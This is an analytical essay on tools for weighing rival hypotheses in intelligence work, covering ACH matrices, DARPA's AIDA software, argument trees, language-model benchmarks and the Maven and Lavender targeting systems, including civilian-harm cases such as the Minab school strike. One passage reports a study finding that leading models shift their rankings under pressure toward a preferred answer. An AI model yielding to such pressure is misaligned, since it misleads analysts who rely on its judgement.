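Defenders of ACH can reply that these tests measure it against the wrong goal. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method especially for controversial issues, when analysts want an "audit trail" showing what they considered and how they reached their judgement. On this view, a matrix is useful if it makes an analyst consider an unwelcome explanation, even if its scores are not probabilities.

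This reply is partly persuasive. In the tribe experiment, analysts using ACH listed more of the evidence and were far more likely to test their conclusions. The experiments also provide little evidence on whether the method helps people think of explanations, because participants in the MITRE, tribe and graffiti tests received the full list of hypotheses. Helping people think of explanations could be the method's main value on real problems. On this point, Dhami and colleagues cite only small studies of 27 junior engineers, in which ACH did not consistently lead to more hypotheses than two other techniques.

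The audit trail was less reliable than the reply requires. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their revised matrix, and only one applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence. A reader relying on those matrices would often have misunderstood why the analysts reached their conclusions. Still, the researchers could find these mismatches only because the analysts had written everything down, and a supervisor could find them the same way.

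The method can be judged against US intelligence agencies' official standards for analysis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, Congress required checks on the quality of analysis. The National Intelligence University notes that the 2002 estimate on Iraq had stated levels of confidence without explaining what they meant. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the resulting rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

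ODNI's *ICD 203* calls for analysts to consider alternatives, separate evidence from assumptions, and name indicators that would change how uncertain they are. The method's eight steps have a place for all three. The directive also calls for analysts to express how likely a judgement is, on a scale from remote to nearly certain, and to state separately how much confidence they have in its basis. An inconsistency score gives neither the likelihood nor the confidence. If the matrix gives the fighter a score of 0 and the airliner 2, the analyst still has to decide, without help from the method, whether a fighter is "likely" or "almost certain".

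Accuracy is one of the directive's nine standards for analytic tradecraft, so a defender cannot dismiss it as someone else's goal. It is also the hardest standard to check when a report is new. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, found that evaluators applied the nine standards fairly consistently and training improved their agreement. They did not test whether reports that score well turn out to be right. An agency could therefore reward well-documented matrices for years without learning whether their conclusions were any better.

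A more promising design would keep the matrix as a record of hypotheses, assumptions and indicators, but have analysts enter a prior at the top of each column and a likelihood in each cell. Software could then calculate the probabilities, flag rows that may repeat the same evidence, and average the results from several analysts. None of the experiments described here tested that combination.

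## Software that generates alternative interpretations for analysts

A matrix can compare only the hypotheses someone has entered. Software can help generate them, either by assembling rival accounts from a collection of documents or by suggesting explanations that no document mentions. Accounts taken from documents are easier to check, but an analyst needs new suggestions when none of the listed hypotheses is true.

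DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a large attempt at the first approach, called Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA). The programme's web page warns that combining separate, incomplete analyses late in the process can produce a "single apparent consensus view" when no real consensus exists. AIDA aimed to keep the alternatives visible and attach a measure of confidence to each. A typical subject was the crash of flight MH17 in Ukraine in 2014. According to *The UTexas system for TAC 2019 SM-KBP Task 3*, by Cheng, Tomkovich and colleagues, explanations for the crash included an attack by Russia-affiliated forces, an attack by the Ukrainian military, terrorism and mechanical failure.

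### From documents to a graph

AIDA's software extracted claims from each document, merged them into one knowledge graph, and then picked out parts of the graph that each formed a possible account of events. In a knowledge graph, points represent people, places, objects and events, and links show how they are connected, such as who carried out an attack. Each link records the passage, image or video that supports it.

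*GAIA at SM-KBP 2020*, by Li, Lin and colleagues, describes one system for the first two stages. A language model extracts events from text by filling in the blanks of a template. Given an article about the Oklahoma City bombing, it combined details from different sentences to record that a man called Elliott supplied a truck to McVeigh for $280.32 at a body shop. Other software found faces, flags and landmarks in pictures and video frames, and matched them to people and places named in the text.

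Merging is risky because a mistake can create an account that appears in no source. The software can attribute two people's actions to one person because their names are similar, or split the evidence about one person who appears under two names.

The first stage can also discard alternatives before anyone asks for them. When two of Li and colleagues' models disagree about whether the Brooklyn Bridge is a "facility" or a "location", the system keeps the answer from the model with better training data. It also drops any proposed date for an event that conflicts with one it has already accepted. Both rules are sensible ways to clean up a graph, but a date that only one source gives may be the first sign that the accepted account is wrong.

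### Several accounts of one event

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set the task for the third stage in its *TAC/TRECVID Streaming Multimedia KBP for AIDA 2019 Evaluation Plan V1.5* (2019). The software received a question as an incomplete graph. In one example, the question was who started the shooting at Maidan, a square in Kyiv, on 20 February 2014. The graph specified a firearm attack, its place and its date, but left the attacker and target blank. Each account the software produced had to fill in the blanks, add related events, and contain no alternatives.

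The form of the question can exclude the right answer. If an analyst asked who attacked MH17, the software could return several attackers, but it could not return "mechanical failure". NIST allowed a question to include several incomplete graphs, so an analyst could add one for an accident, but only after thinking of that possibility.

Cheng and colleagues' system began with the few claims that matched the question. A neural network then added neighbouring claims one at a time, choosing those that seemed to belong to the same story. Finally, a set of rules removed impossible claims, such as a sniper attacking himself.

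Andersen, Wicke and colleagues, in *KB Construction and Hypothesis Generation Using SAMSON*, took a different approach because exact searches often found nothing in such error-prone graphs. Their software also accepted near matches. A search for "Putin" could accept "Mr. Putin" at a confidence of 0.75 or, at 0.4, a group of names that included "Jozef Putin". It scored each account by adding up a value for every link:

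Score = sum of (connection bonus × confidence ÷ frequency)

Confidence is how closely the link matches the question. Frequency is how often the link's elements appear across the best accounts, and the bonus rewards links that connect to others in the same account. Leaving out the bonus, a close match with a confidence of 0.9 whose elements appear four times adds 0.225 to the score, while a poor match with a confidence of 0.4 whose elements appear once adds 0.4. Favoring rarer elements helps the software produce a varied list, but it means that the score is not the probability that an account is true.

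Andersen and colleagues wanted mutually inconsistent accounts, but their method required only that each account contain at least one link that the other lacked. Two accounts could therefore qualify by describing different details of the same attack. The loose matching could also put incompatible claims in one account.

NIST's plan included a separate test in which the software reprocessed documents using a "what if" account. It could change its prior probabilities to resolve ambiguities in line with that account. Context can help to identify a blurred vehicle, but an analyst who then treats the identification as evidence for the account counts the original assumption twice. The Vincennes crew may have made a similar mistake when they read the altitude figures as those of an attacking F-14.

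### What NIST's scores showed

NIST measured whether the documents supported each link, whether the events were relevant to the question, and whether the parts of an account were compatible. It also measured how well the accounts together covered the "prevailing theories" that human annotators had found in the documents. Assessors reviewed up to 14 accounts per question.

Cheng and colleagues report the official scores for their system, which used automatically built graphs in three runs and a graph made by human annotators in a fourth.

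| | Automatic graphs | Human-made graph |
|---|---|---|
| Links that the documents supported | 25–37% | 80% |
| Links that were compatible with the rest | 36–45% | 86% |
| Events and relations that were fully relevant | 16–33% | 83% |
| Links in the prevailing theories that the accounts matched | 0–0.3% | 1% |

Errors in extracting and merging claims probably explain most of the gap between the columns. They also lowered the compatibility score, because NIST automatically counted an unsupported link as incompatible. The figures may therefore overstate how often the system's accounts contradicted themselves.

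Even with the human-made graph, the system recovered only 1% of the links in the prevailing theories, so better extraction would not have fixed the last row. The system tended to choose fewer than two events or relations for each person, place or object, whether the graph offered about three or over 500. Its training graphs, made by mixing Wikipedia articles, were mostly much sparser than the real ones, and Cheng and colleagues suspect this was the cause. The measure is strict, since an account could name the right attacker and still score low for missing most of the surrounding detail. But an analyst would have learned little about the rival theories from accounts that left out so much.

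These are one team's results from 2019, and other teams may have done better. The design of the test matters more for judging this kind of software today. NIST did not score whether a claim was true or its source credible, so propaganda that the software extracted accurately counted as correct. The "importance" value that ranked the accounts combined confidence, relevance and how central each claim was to its story, so an analyst could not have used it as a posterior probability. NIST also did not test whether the value was calibrated.

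The programme's last evaluation used documents about COVID-19. NIST's *TAC Streaming Multimedia KBP for AIDA Phase 3 Evaluation Plan V1.4* (2022) called for ranked lists of claims, such as who can catch the virus, along with who made each claim and whether that person believed it. NIST's weights favoured novelty, so a completely filled-in claim with new content could earn 119.5 points, while the same claim from a different person could earn 23.5. The top claim in a high-scoring list was therefore not necessarily the most probable. This order suits someone who wants to see the range of opinion, but a reader used to search results could easily mistake it for a ranking by strength.

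### The missing caesium canister

Argument-tree software leaves more of the work to the analyst and makes source credibility central. *Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis*, by Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, describes a fictional analyst, Mavis, who reads that a canister of radioactive caesium-137 is missing from a company's warehouse in Maryland. She wonders whether terrorists will use it in a dirty bomb, a device that spreads radioactive material. The software, TIACRITIS, helps her set out what would have to be true for that to happen, and each step has its own competing explanations.

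| Step towards a bomb | Rival explanations |
|---|---|
| The canister is missing | The report is wrong |
| Someone stole it | Someone misplaced it, or the company is using it in a project |
| The thief is linked to a terrorist organisation | The thief is a competitor or an employee |
| The organisation will build a dirty bomb | None given |
| It will set off the bomb in Washington | None given |

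Each hypothesis implies evidence to look for. If the canister is really missing, then it was once in the warehouse, it is no longer there, and nobody checked it out. Mavis contacts the warehouse supervisor, Ralph, who confirms all three and adds that the lock on the storage locker appears to have been forced. Security video shows someone loading a container into a rental truck, and a guard recorded a truck there the day before the loss was discovered. Mavis and the software conclude that theft is very likely. She finds no evidence that anyone misplaced the canister, and Grace, a company vice president, says none of the company's projects uses caesium-137.

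Mavis must also judge whether to believe Ralph. The software divides this judgment into his competence (whether he had access to the facts and understood them) and his credibility (whether he is truthful, objective and able to observe accurately). The same questions apply to Grace, who might not want to admit that her company had mishandled radioactive material. In NIST's test, both statements would have counted as correct if the software had extracted them accurately.

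TIACRITIS expresses probabilities in words, with "likely" meaning 55–75% in one example. It rates a report's support for a hypothesis as the lower of two ratings, how believable the report is and how strongly it would support the hypothesis if true. When several reports support the same hypothesis, it uses only the strongest support. This prevents repeated reports from creating false certainty, but it also means that additional independent reports don't raise the probability as they should. For example, if the odds of theft start out even and each of two independent reports would alone raise the probability to 75%, together they should raise it to 90%, but the software would leave it at 75%.

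When a hypothesis requires several things to be true, the analyst can also give it the weakest of their ratings. This can greatly overstate the probability of a hypothesis that depends on a long chain of steps. If each of the five steps towards a bomb has a 75% chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance of an attack on Washington is 24%, but its rating under this rule would be "likely".

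The tree makes a missing rival explanation easier to notice because Mavis has to ask at every step what else could be true, but she still has to think of the answers. The software learns ways to break down a problem from earlier cases and can suggest them, but they may help less when a new case is unlike the earlier ones. The canister story illustrates the method but does not test whether it improves analysts' judgement.

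### Language models as a source of hypotheses

A language model can suggest explanations that the documents don't contain and the analyst hasn't considered. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models do this. Its benchmark, HypoArena, contains 988 cases, of which 103 come from US accident investigations and the rest from science, finance and computer failures. Software rewrote each finished report to remove its conclusions, leaving the facts that an investigator might have had before reaching them. The models then proposed hypotheses, with evidence or checks for each. They had to give one main hypothesis for each scientific case but could give several for the others.

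Another language model compared the answers in pairs on how well they fitted the facts, how well each hypothesis was argued and how useful they were. For longer lists, it also compared how broad and distinct the hypotheses were. Human experts made 1,500 comparisons of the same kind and ranked the models in almost the same order.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above a reference answer drawn from the experts' own reports. In accident investigation, the domain closest to intelligence work, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. This does not mean that it outperformed the investigators, because they never wrote a list of hypotheses for the comparison. Software used their reports to reconstruct what such a list might have been.

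More importantly, the judges scored how plausible the hypotheses looked given the facts, not whether they included the true cause, so a broad, well-argued list could win without it. The models also did not have to give probabilities, so the results don't measure calibration. Accident reports would allow a direct test because many contain an official finding. Researchers could count how often that finding appears anywhere in a model's list and how often it comes first, and check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

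Zhong and colleagues also let the models use 12 techniques adapted from intelligence analysis, including ACH. The effects ranged from a gain of 88 rating points for Kimi K2.5, the lowest-ranked model, to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6. Overall, a model's original strength had little relationship to how much it gained. One problem was "candidate compression", in which a method meant to keep alternatives open can lead a model to drop some of its hypotheses.

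Using a model to rank hypotheses raises further problems. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that the most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular answer. An analyst who asks "How strong is the case that terrorists took the canister?" might therefore get a different ranking from one who asks what happened to it. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) adds that a chatbot needs to give consistent answers to a repeated question, which earlier studies of accuracy in that field had not checked. The models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, but an analyst can still easily check for consistency by asking again in different words.

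Analysts can also use a model to test explanations they wrote themselves. In the intelligence example in *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst writes two competing five-year judgements and uses a language model and a diagram of the arguments to compare each with a collection of documents. The researchers asked experts whether the tool met real needs, which can show whether analysts would want to use it but not whether it makes their judgements more accurate. Because the analyst supplies both judgements, the example does not address the problem of overlooking a third.

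### Does a longer list solve the problem?

Machine generation can reduce the risk that a list omits the correct explanation, but not remove it. AIDA's accounts depended mainly on claims in the documents, the types of event its designers had defined, and the question asked. A language model is less constrained, but nobody can tell from a long list whether it includes the correct explanation. Several models might also miss the same explanation if they learned from similar texts, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the list was complete. A display that uses machine suggestions should still include a "something else" option.

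Adding hypotheses can also make a display worse if their probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model adds ten far-fetched explanations for the radar contact from the opening section, and the original three split the remaining probability in their old proportions.

| | Original list | Ten additions at 0.1% each | Ten additions at 3% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 58% | 57% | 41% |
| Airliner | 29% | 29% | 20% |
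| Friendly military | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| All ten additions | – | 1% | 30% |

The last two columns contain the same hypotheses. If the correct probability for each addition is 0.1%, rating each at 3% lowers the fighter's probability from above 50% to below it, which could change a decision to fire. None of the ten looks important at 3%, so an officer might not notice that together they have changed the result. A model that is good at generating explanations may not be good at distinguishing a probability of 0.1% from one of 3%.

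Fluent writing could make this worse. A detailed story about a thief, a truck and a terrorist cell cannot be more probable than the bare statement that someone stole the canister, because the story includes the theft, but it may seem more convincing. Andersen and colleagues' scoring gave a bonus to connected accounts, and HypoArena's judges rewarded well-justified ones. These are reasonable measures of a useful explanation, but they could favour a good story over a probable one. Jurors organise evidence into stories, as the Navy's designers knew, so a fluent account could plausibly raise an analyst's belief in a weak hypothesis. Neither NIST's evaluation nor HypoArena measured this effect. A direct test would give analysts the same weak hypothesis as either a single line or a polished paragraph with no extra evidence, and compare the probabilities they assign.

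Until someone runs such tests, it makes sense to use a model's suggestions mainly as a list of things to check. The explanation that the company was using the canister in a project turned out to be very unlikely, but it was worth listing because it gave Mavis a reason to contact Grace.

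## The Maven Smart System: what targeting staff are shown

Software that generates rival explanations is still mostly experimental, but the US military already relies on software that finds targets. Its main platform for this is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. The system grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

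### From a yellow box to a strike order

CSIS reconstructs the workflow from the Pentagon's public demonstrations, Palantir's documents and Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. A target found in an image passes through these steps:

1. Computer-vision software searches satellite or drone video and labels possible targets, which appear inside yellow boxes.
2. An analyst reviews and validates the label.
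3. The system shows the object on a map, along with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces and civilians.
4. A user selects the object as a target.
5. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. The user orders the strike and watches its effects through the same sensors.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* explains that Maven also identifies potential targets by cross-referencing public information with classified records, such as those of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). In the wider planning process, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners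 turn the database into a war plan. Pentagon policy requires a person to select every target.

People therefore review a target at several points, but the only on-screen alternatives CSIS describes are ranked weapons for striking the same object. A user who compares their flight times has already accepted one identification of that object.

### What the screen shows about doubt

CSIS describes the yellow box and its label but does not mention a confidence score or a second possible label. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* and *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, also mention neither. The system may still have these features, since it runs on classified networks and each account covers only part of it.

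| Sign of doubt | What these accounts describe |
|---|---|
| Confidence score for a label | Nothing |
| Threshold a detection must pass to get a box | Nothing |
| Second or third possible label | Nothing |
| Age of the source data | Nothing about Maven's screen |
| Whether AI produced the information | A standard disclosure on intelligence products made with AI |

The disclosure comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. It shows an officer where a product came from, but not how likely the product is to be wrong.

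A threshold could remove alternatives before anyone reviews them. As an invented example, suppose the software gives well-calibrated scores to three vehicles. It draws a box around a vehicle only when the top score is at least 50%, and the box shows only the top label.

| Software's scores | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher 95%, fuel truck 4%, bus 1% | "Missile launcher" | Very little of importance |
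| Missile launcher 55%, fuel truck 40%, bus 5% | "Missile launcher" | A fuel truck is nearly as likely |
| Missile launcher 45%, fuel truck 30%, bus 25% | No box | A missile launcher is the most likely explanation |

The identifications of the first two vehicles look equally certain, and a reviewer may miss the third vehicle entirely. The reviewer could still catch the second error by examining the image, but would have to think of a fuel truck without any prompt from the screen.

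Reviewers can also see the label before they have formed a view. According to Defense One, commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them within minutes, with the detections already marked. To disagree with a label, an officer who never sees the unmarked image has to reject an existing answer instead of reaching one independently. Once the object is on the map, later users may not look at the image at all.

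Language models could also use these labels in later analysis. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. If a model received only the top label for each of ten vehicles like the second one in the table, it would count ten missile launchers, although the scores imply five or six. CSIS does not specify whether the models also receive the scores.

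Reviewers may also have little time. Airwars quotes a former head of the geospatial agency as saying that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, and that a 20-person team using it outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If 20 people had to check 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

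### How accurate are the detections?

The published accuracy figures are old or hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites figures from Manson's book for the first-generation models, which the military began using in late 2017. Their detection accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions was below 30%, and at times below 10%.

In an older comparison, Maven's accuracy was near 60% and human analysts' was 84%. Image-recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are not an estimate of how Maven performs now.

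Airwars wrote in March 2026 that accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause problems. It doesn't date the measurement, which may well be old. CSIS says the whole system's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

A single percentage would not tell an analyst how much to trust a box. Suppose a region contains 100 missile launchers and 9,900 other vehicles, and engineers can choose between two thresholds.

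| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers that get a box | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Other vehicles that get a box | 198 of 9,900 | 20 of 9,900 |
| Share of boxes that contain a launcher | 31% | 75% |

A box is much more trustworthy at the second setting, even though the first setting finds 90% of launchers and the second finds 60%. Someone could call those percentages accuracy, but an analyst needs to know the figure in the last row, which changes whenever the software moves to a place with a different mix of vehicles.

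A box marked "vehicle" can be correct and still leave open the important question of whether the occupants are fighters or passers-by. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, recounts how Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

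The military may not record which decisions used such detections, and without those records engineers cannot check how often the detections led to sound decisions or test the system's calibration in combat. After US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that one of the strikes had unintentionally killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson said there was no indication that it was used in the targeting, but that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described.

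### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a US Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. O'Connor also reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the explanation below rests largely on preliminary findings and anonymous officials.

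The clearest error was in the records. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that the building was inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. *Iranian School Appeared on US List of Targets* (Newser, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the school was on the US target list and that planners may have mistaken it for a military site.

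None of these accounts attributes the strike to a sensor error or to software that misread an image. The available images contained good evidence that the building's use had changed, but the target record did not reflect it. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

Human review failed repeatedly. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that an analyst had raised concerns about the building as early as 2019, but that staff kept revalidating it as a military target. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, adds that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Air Force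 Times reports that the defence secretary had also cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one the month of the strike.

Accounts conflict on AI's role in the school strike. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary assessment that the school was put on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. But it also cites officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports similar views from former military officials. Defense One infers that Maven let staff select targets faster than they could verify them. That may be true, but Kaine's letter describes a building that had been on a target list for years, so the military had ample time to check it before the war.

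The evidence for the old record and the bypassed warnings is stronger than the evidence for any fault in the software. No source here shows what Maven's screen displayed about the building, or that the display contributed to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the warnings were in the Pentagon's target-development platform but does not identify that platform as Maven.

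Still, a display could build on these warnings to make old evidence more useful. A warning that a record is old leaves the officer to work out what might have changed, and it may seem routine if many targets carry it. Suppose 2% of military buildings are converted to civilian use each year. After ten years, a given building has an 18% chance of no longer being military. Suppose also that one in five converted buildings has an outdoor play area, compared with one in a hundred military buildings. If satellite images show a play area, the chance that the building has become civilian rises to 82%.

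A screen that read "military building, last confirmed ten years ago; possible school, play area visible" would have given a much stronger reason to stop than "intelligence out of date". That warning would have worked only if someone had linked the new images to the old record. It might have made no difference to commanders who were willing to bypass warnings. For them, a rule that blocked a strike until an analyst had checked recent images would probably have been more effective than better wording.

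The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Cohen reported that analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence. A US official told him that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and the official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions had often led to civilian casualties in the past, and that AI could speed up this kind of error if it merely copied existing tasks.

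### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars published a study by Shabibi of how civilian harm changed after Project Maven's software reached Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared reported US strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny reports the study's counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
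| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row follows from the first two. If strikes had kept killing civilians at the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven could have contributed to the number of strikes by finding more targets, and to the toll per strike by finding worse ones.

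The study cannot show that Maven increased civilian deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the study compares two periods rather than strikes with and without Maven. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a requirement for near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without AI. The rise from 1 in 7 to about 1 in 5 could also be chance, because there were only 64 strikes in the first period.

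The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page, notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so data collection methods may have changed during the second period. The page also estimates 91 to 167 locally reported civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions. The study's minimum for just four years is 104, which suggests that the study includes less certain cases or newer information.

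The published article includes no response from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. US Africa Command has previously rejected counts like these. In 2020 it maintained that more than a decade of operations in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020).

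Shabibi's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is therefore sound. The figures are weak evidence that it increased harm, and they do not show whether analysts trusted its labels too much.

### Lavender's single score

Reporting on Lavender, an Israeli targeting tool, describes its output as a single score for how suspicious each person appears, which is simpler than a label with alternatives. The Israeli military disputes this reporting.

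Airwars reports that Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets from their apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

A single score gives an analyst little to check. Suppose someone scores 80 out of 100 because his phone has often been in contact with known militants. He could be a militant, a militant's brother, or someone who bought a militant's old phone. The score combines these possibilities, so a commander who lowers the cut-off from 80 to 70 adds people to the list without seeing which innocent explanations become more common. A display could list the alternatives along with the evidence that would distinguish them, such as when the phone last changed hands. An analyst with 20 seconds could not obtain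 that evidence, but could see that nobody had checked it.

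## Experiments with AI advice that shows confidence or several answers

Published accounts of Maven and Lavender do not show how often staff accept a wrong output. Experimenters can measure this because they know the right answers in advance, but most of their participants are people doing simple tasks online for a small payment.

### Friend or enemy aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia, whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants practised on five aircraft with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more, with some features hidden. After most answers they received advice from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" and could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser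 either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

People changed their answer 23% of the time. If the experimental conditions were equally common, the advice was right half the time and contradicted about half of all first answers. Assuming that nobody changed an answer the adviser agreed with, people switched in about 46% of disagreements. They switched more often when the adviser was well tested. They followed human advisers more than AI ones when the adviser was well tested, but followed AI more when it was still in testing. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got them all wrong.

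Horowitz and Kahn measured experience with AI using one index that combined knowledge, familiarity and use. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% at the top. The researchers think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 and the highest score was nearly 0.9. The 16% therefore depends on few people and on the shape of the fitted curve.

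The switching rates show how persuasive the advice was, but they don't measure automation bias, or trusting the advice too much, because someone who switches to the right answer has used the advice well. A separate analysis comes closer by measuring the share of advice-driven changes that corrected a mistake instead of creating one. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as experience with AI increased.

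In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The figures for AI advice cover only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
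|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The number of rounds casts doubt on the conclusion Kahn and colleagues draw from the last row, that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to follow good advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there would be about 524 easier rounds with advice. The study counted 516, so it seems to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected the advice. Since the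 advice was right in about half the rounds and few people switched answers, both groups would score close to 50% even if nobody distrusted the AI.

The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. One possible explanation is that the civilians did little better than chance in practice, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. However, the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Another is that the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when many more people had used AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the matched civilians made almost no distinction. The cadets' response to the description was sensible, although in this experiment it had no connection with how often the advice was right.

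### How to build a prediction set

The adviser in these experiments gave one answer. A prediction set gives a list that should contain the true answer at a chosen rate. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain the usual method, called split conformal prediction. For the radar contact from the opening section, it would work like this:

1. **Score past cases.** Engineers collect contacts whose true identity they know and which they did not use to train the software. Each contact's score is 1 minus the software's confidence in the true identity, so a high score means that the software did badly. With nine contacts, the confidence in the true identity might be 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10. The scores then run from 0.05 to 0.90.
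2. **Choose a cut-off.** For a rate of 80%, the engineers multiply 0.8 by the number of past cases plus one, which gives 8, and take the eighth-lowest score. Here that is 0.75.
3. **List every label that passes.** A label passes if 1 minus its confidence is no more than 0.75, which means a confidence of at least 0.25.

For a rate of 90%, the engineers would take the ninth-lowest score, and a label would need a confidence of only 0.10.

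| Confidence in fighter, airliner, friendly military | List at 80% | List at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | Fighter | Fighter |
| 0.58, 0.29, 0.13 | Fighter, airliner | All three |
| 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | All three | All three |

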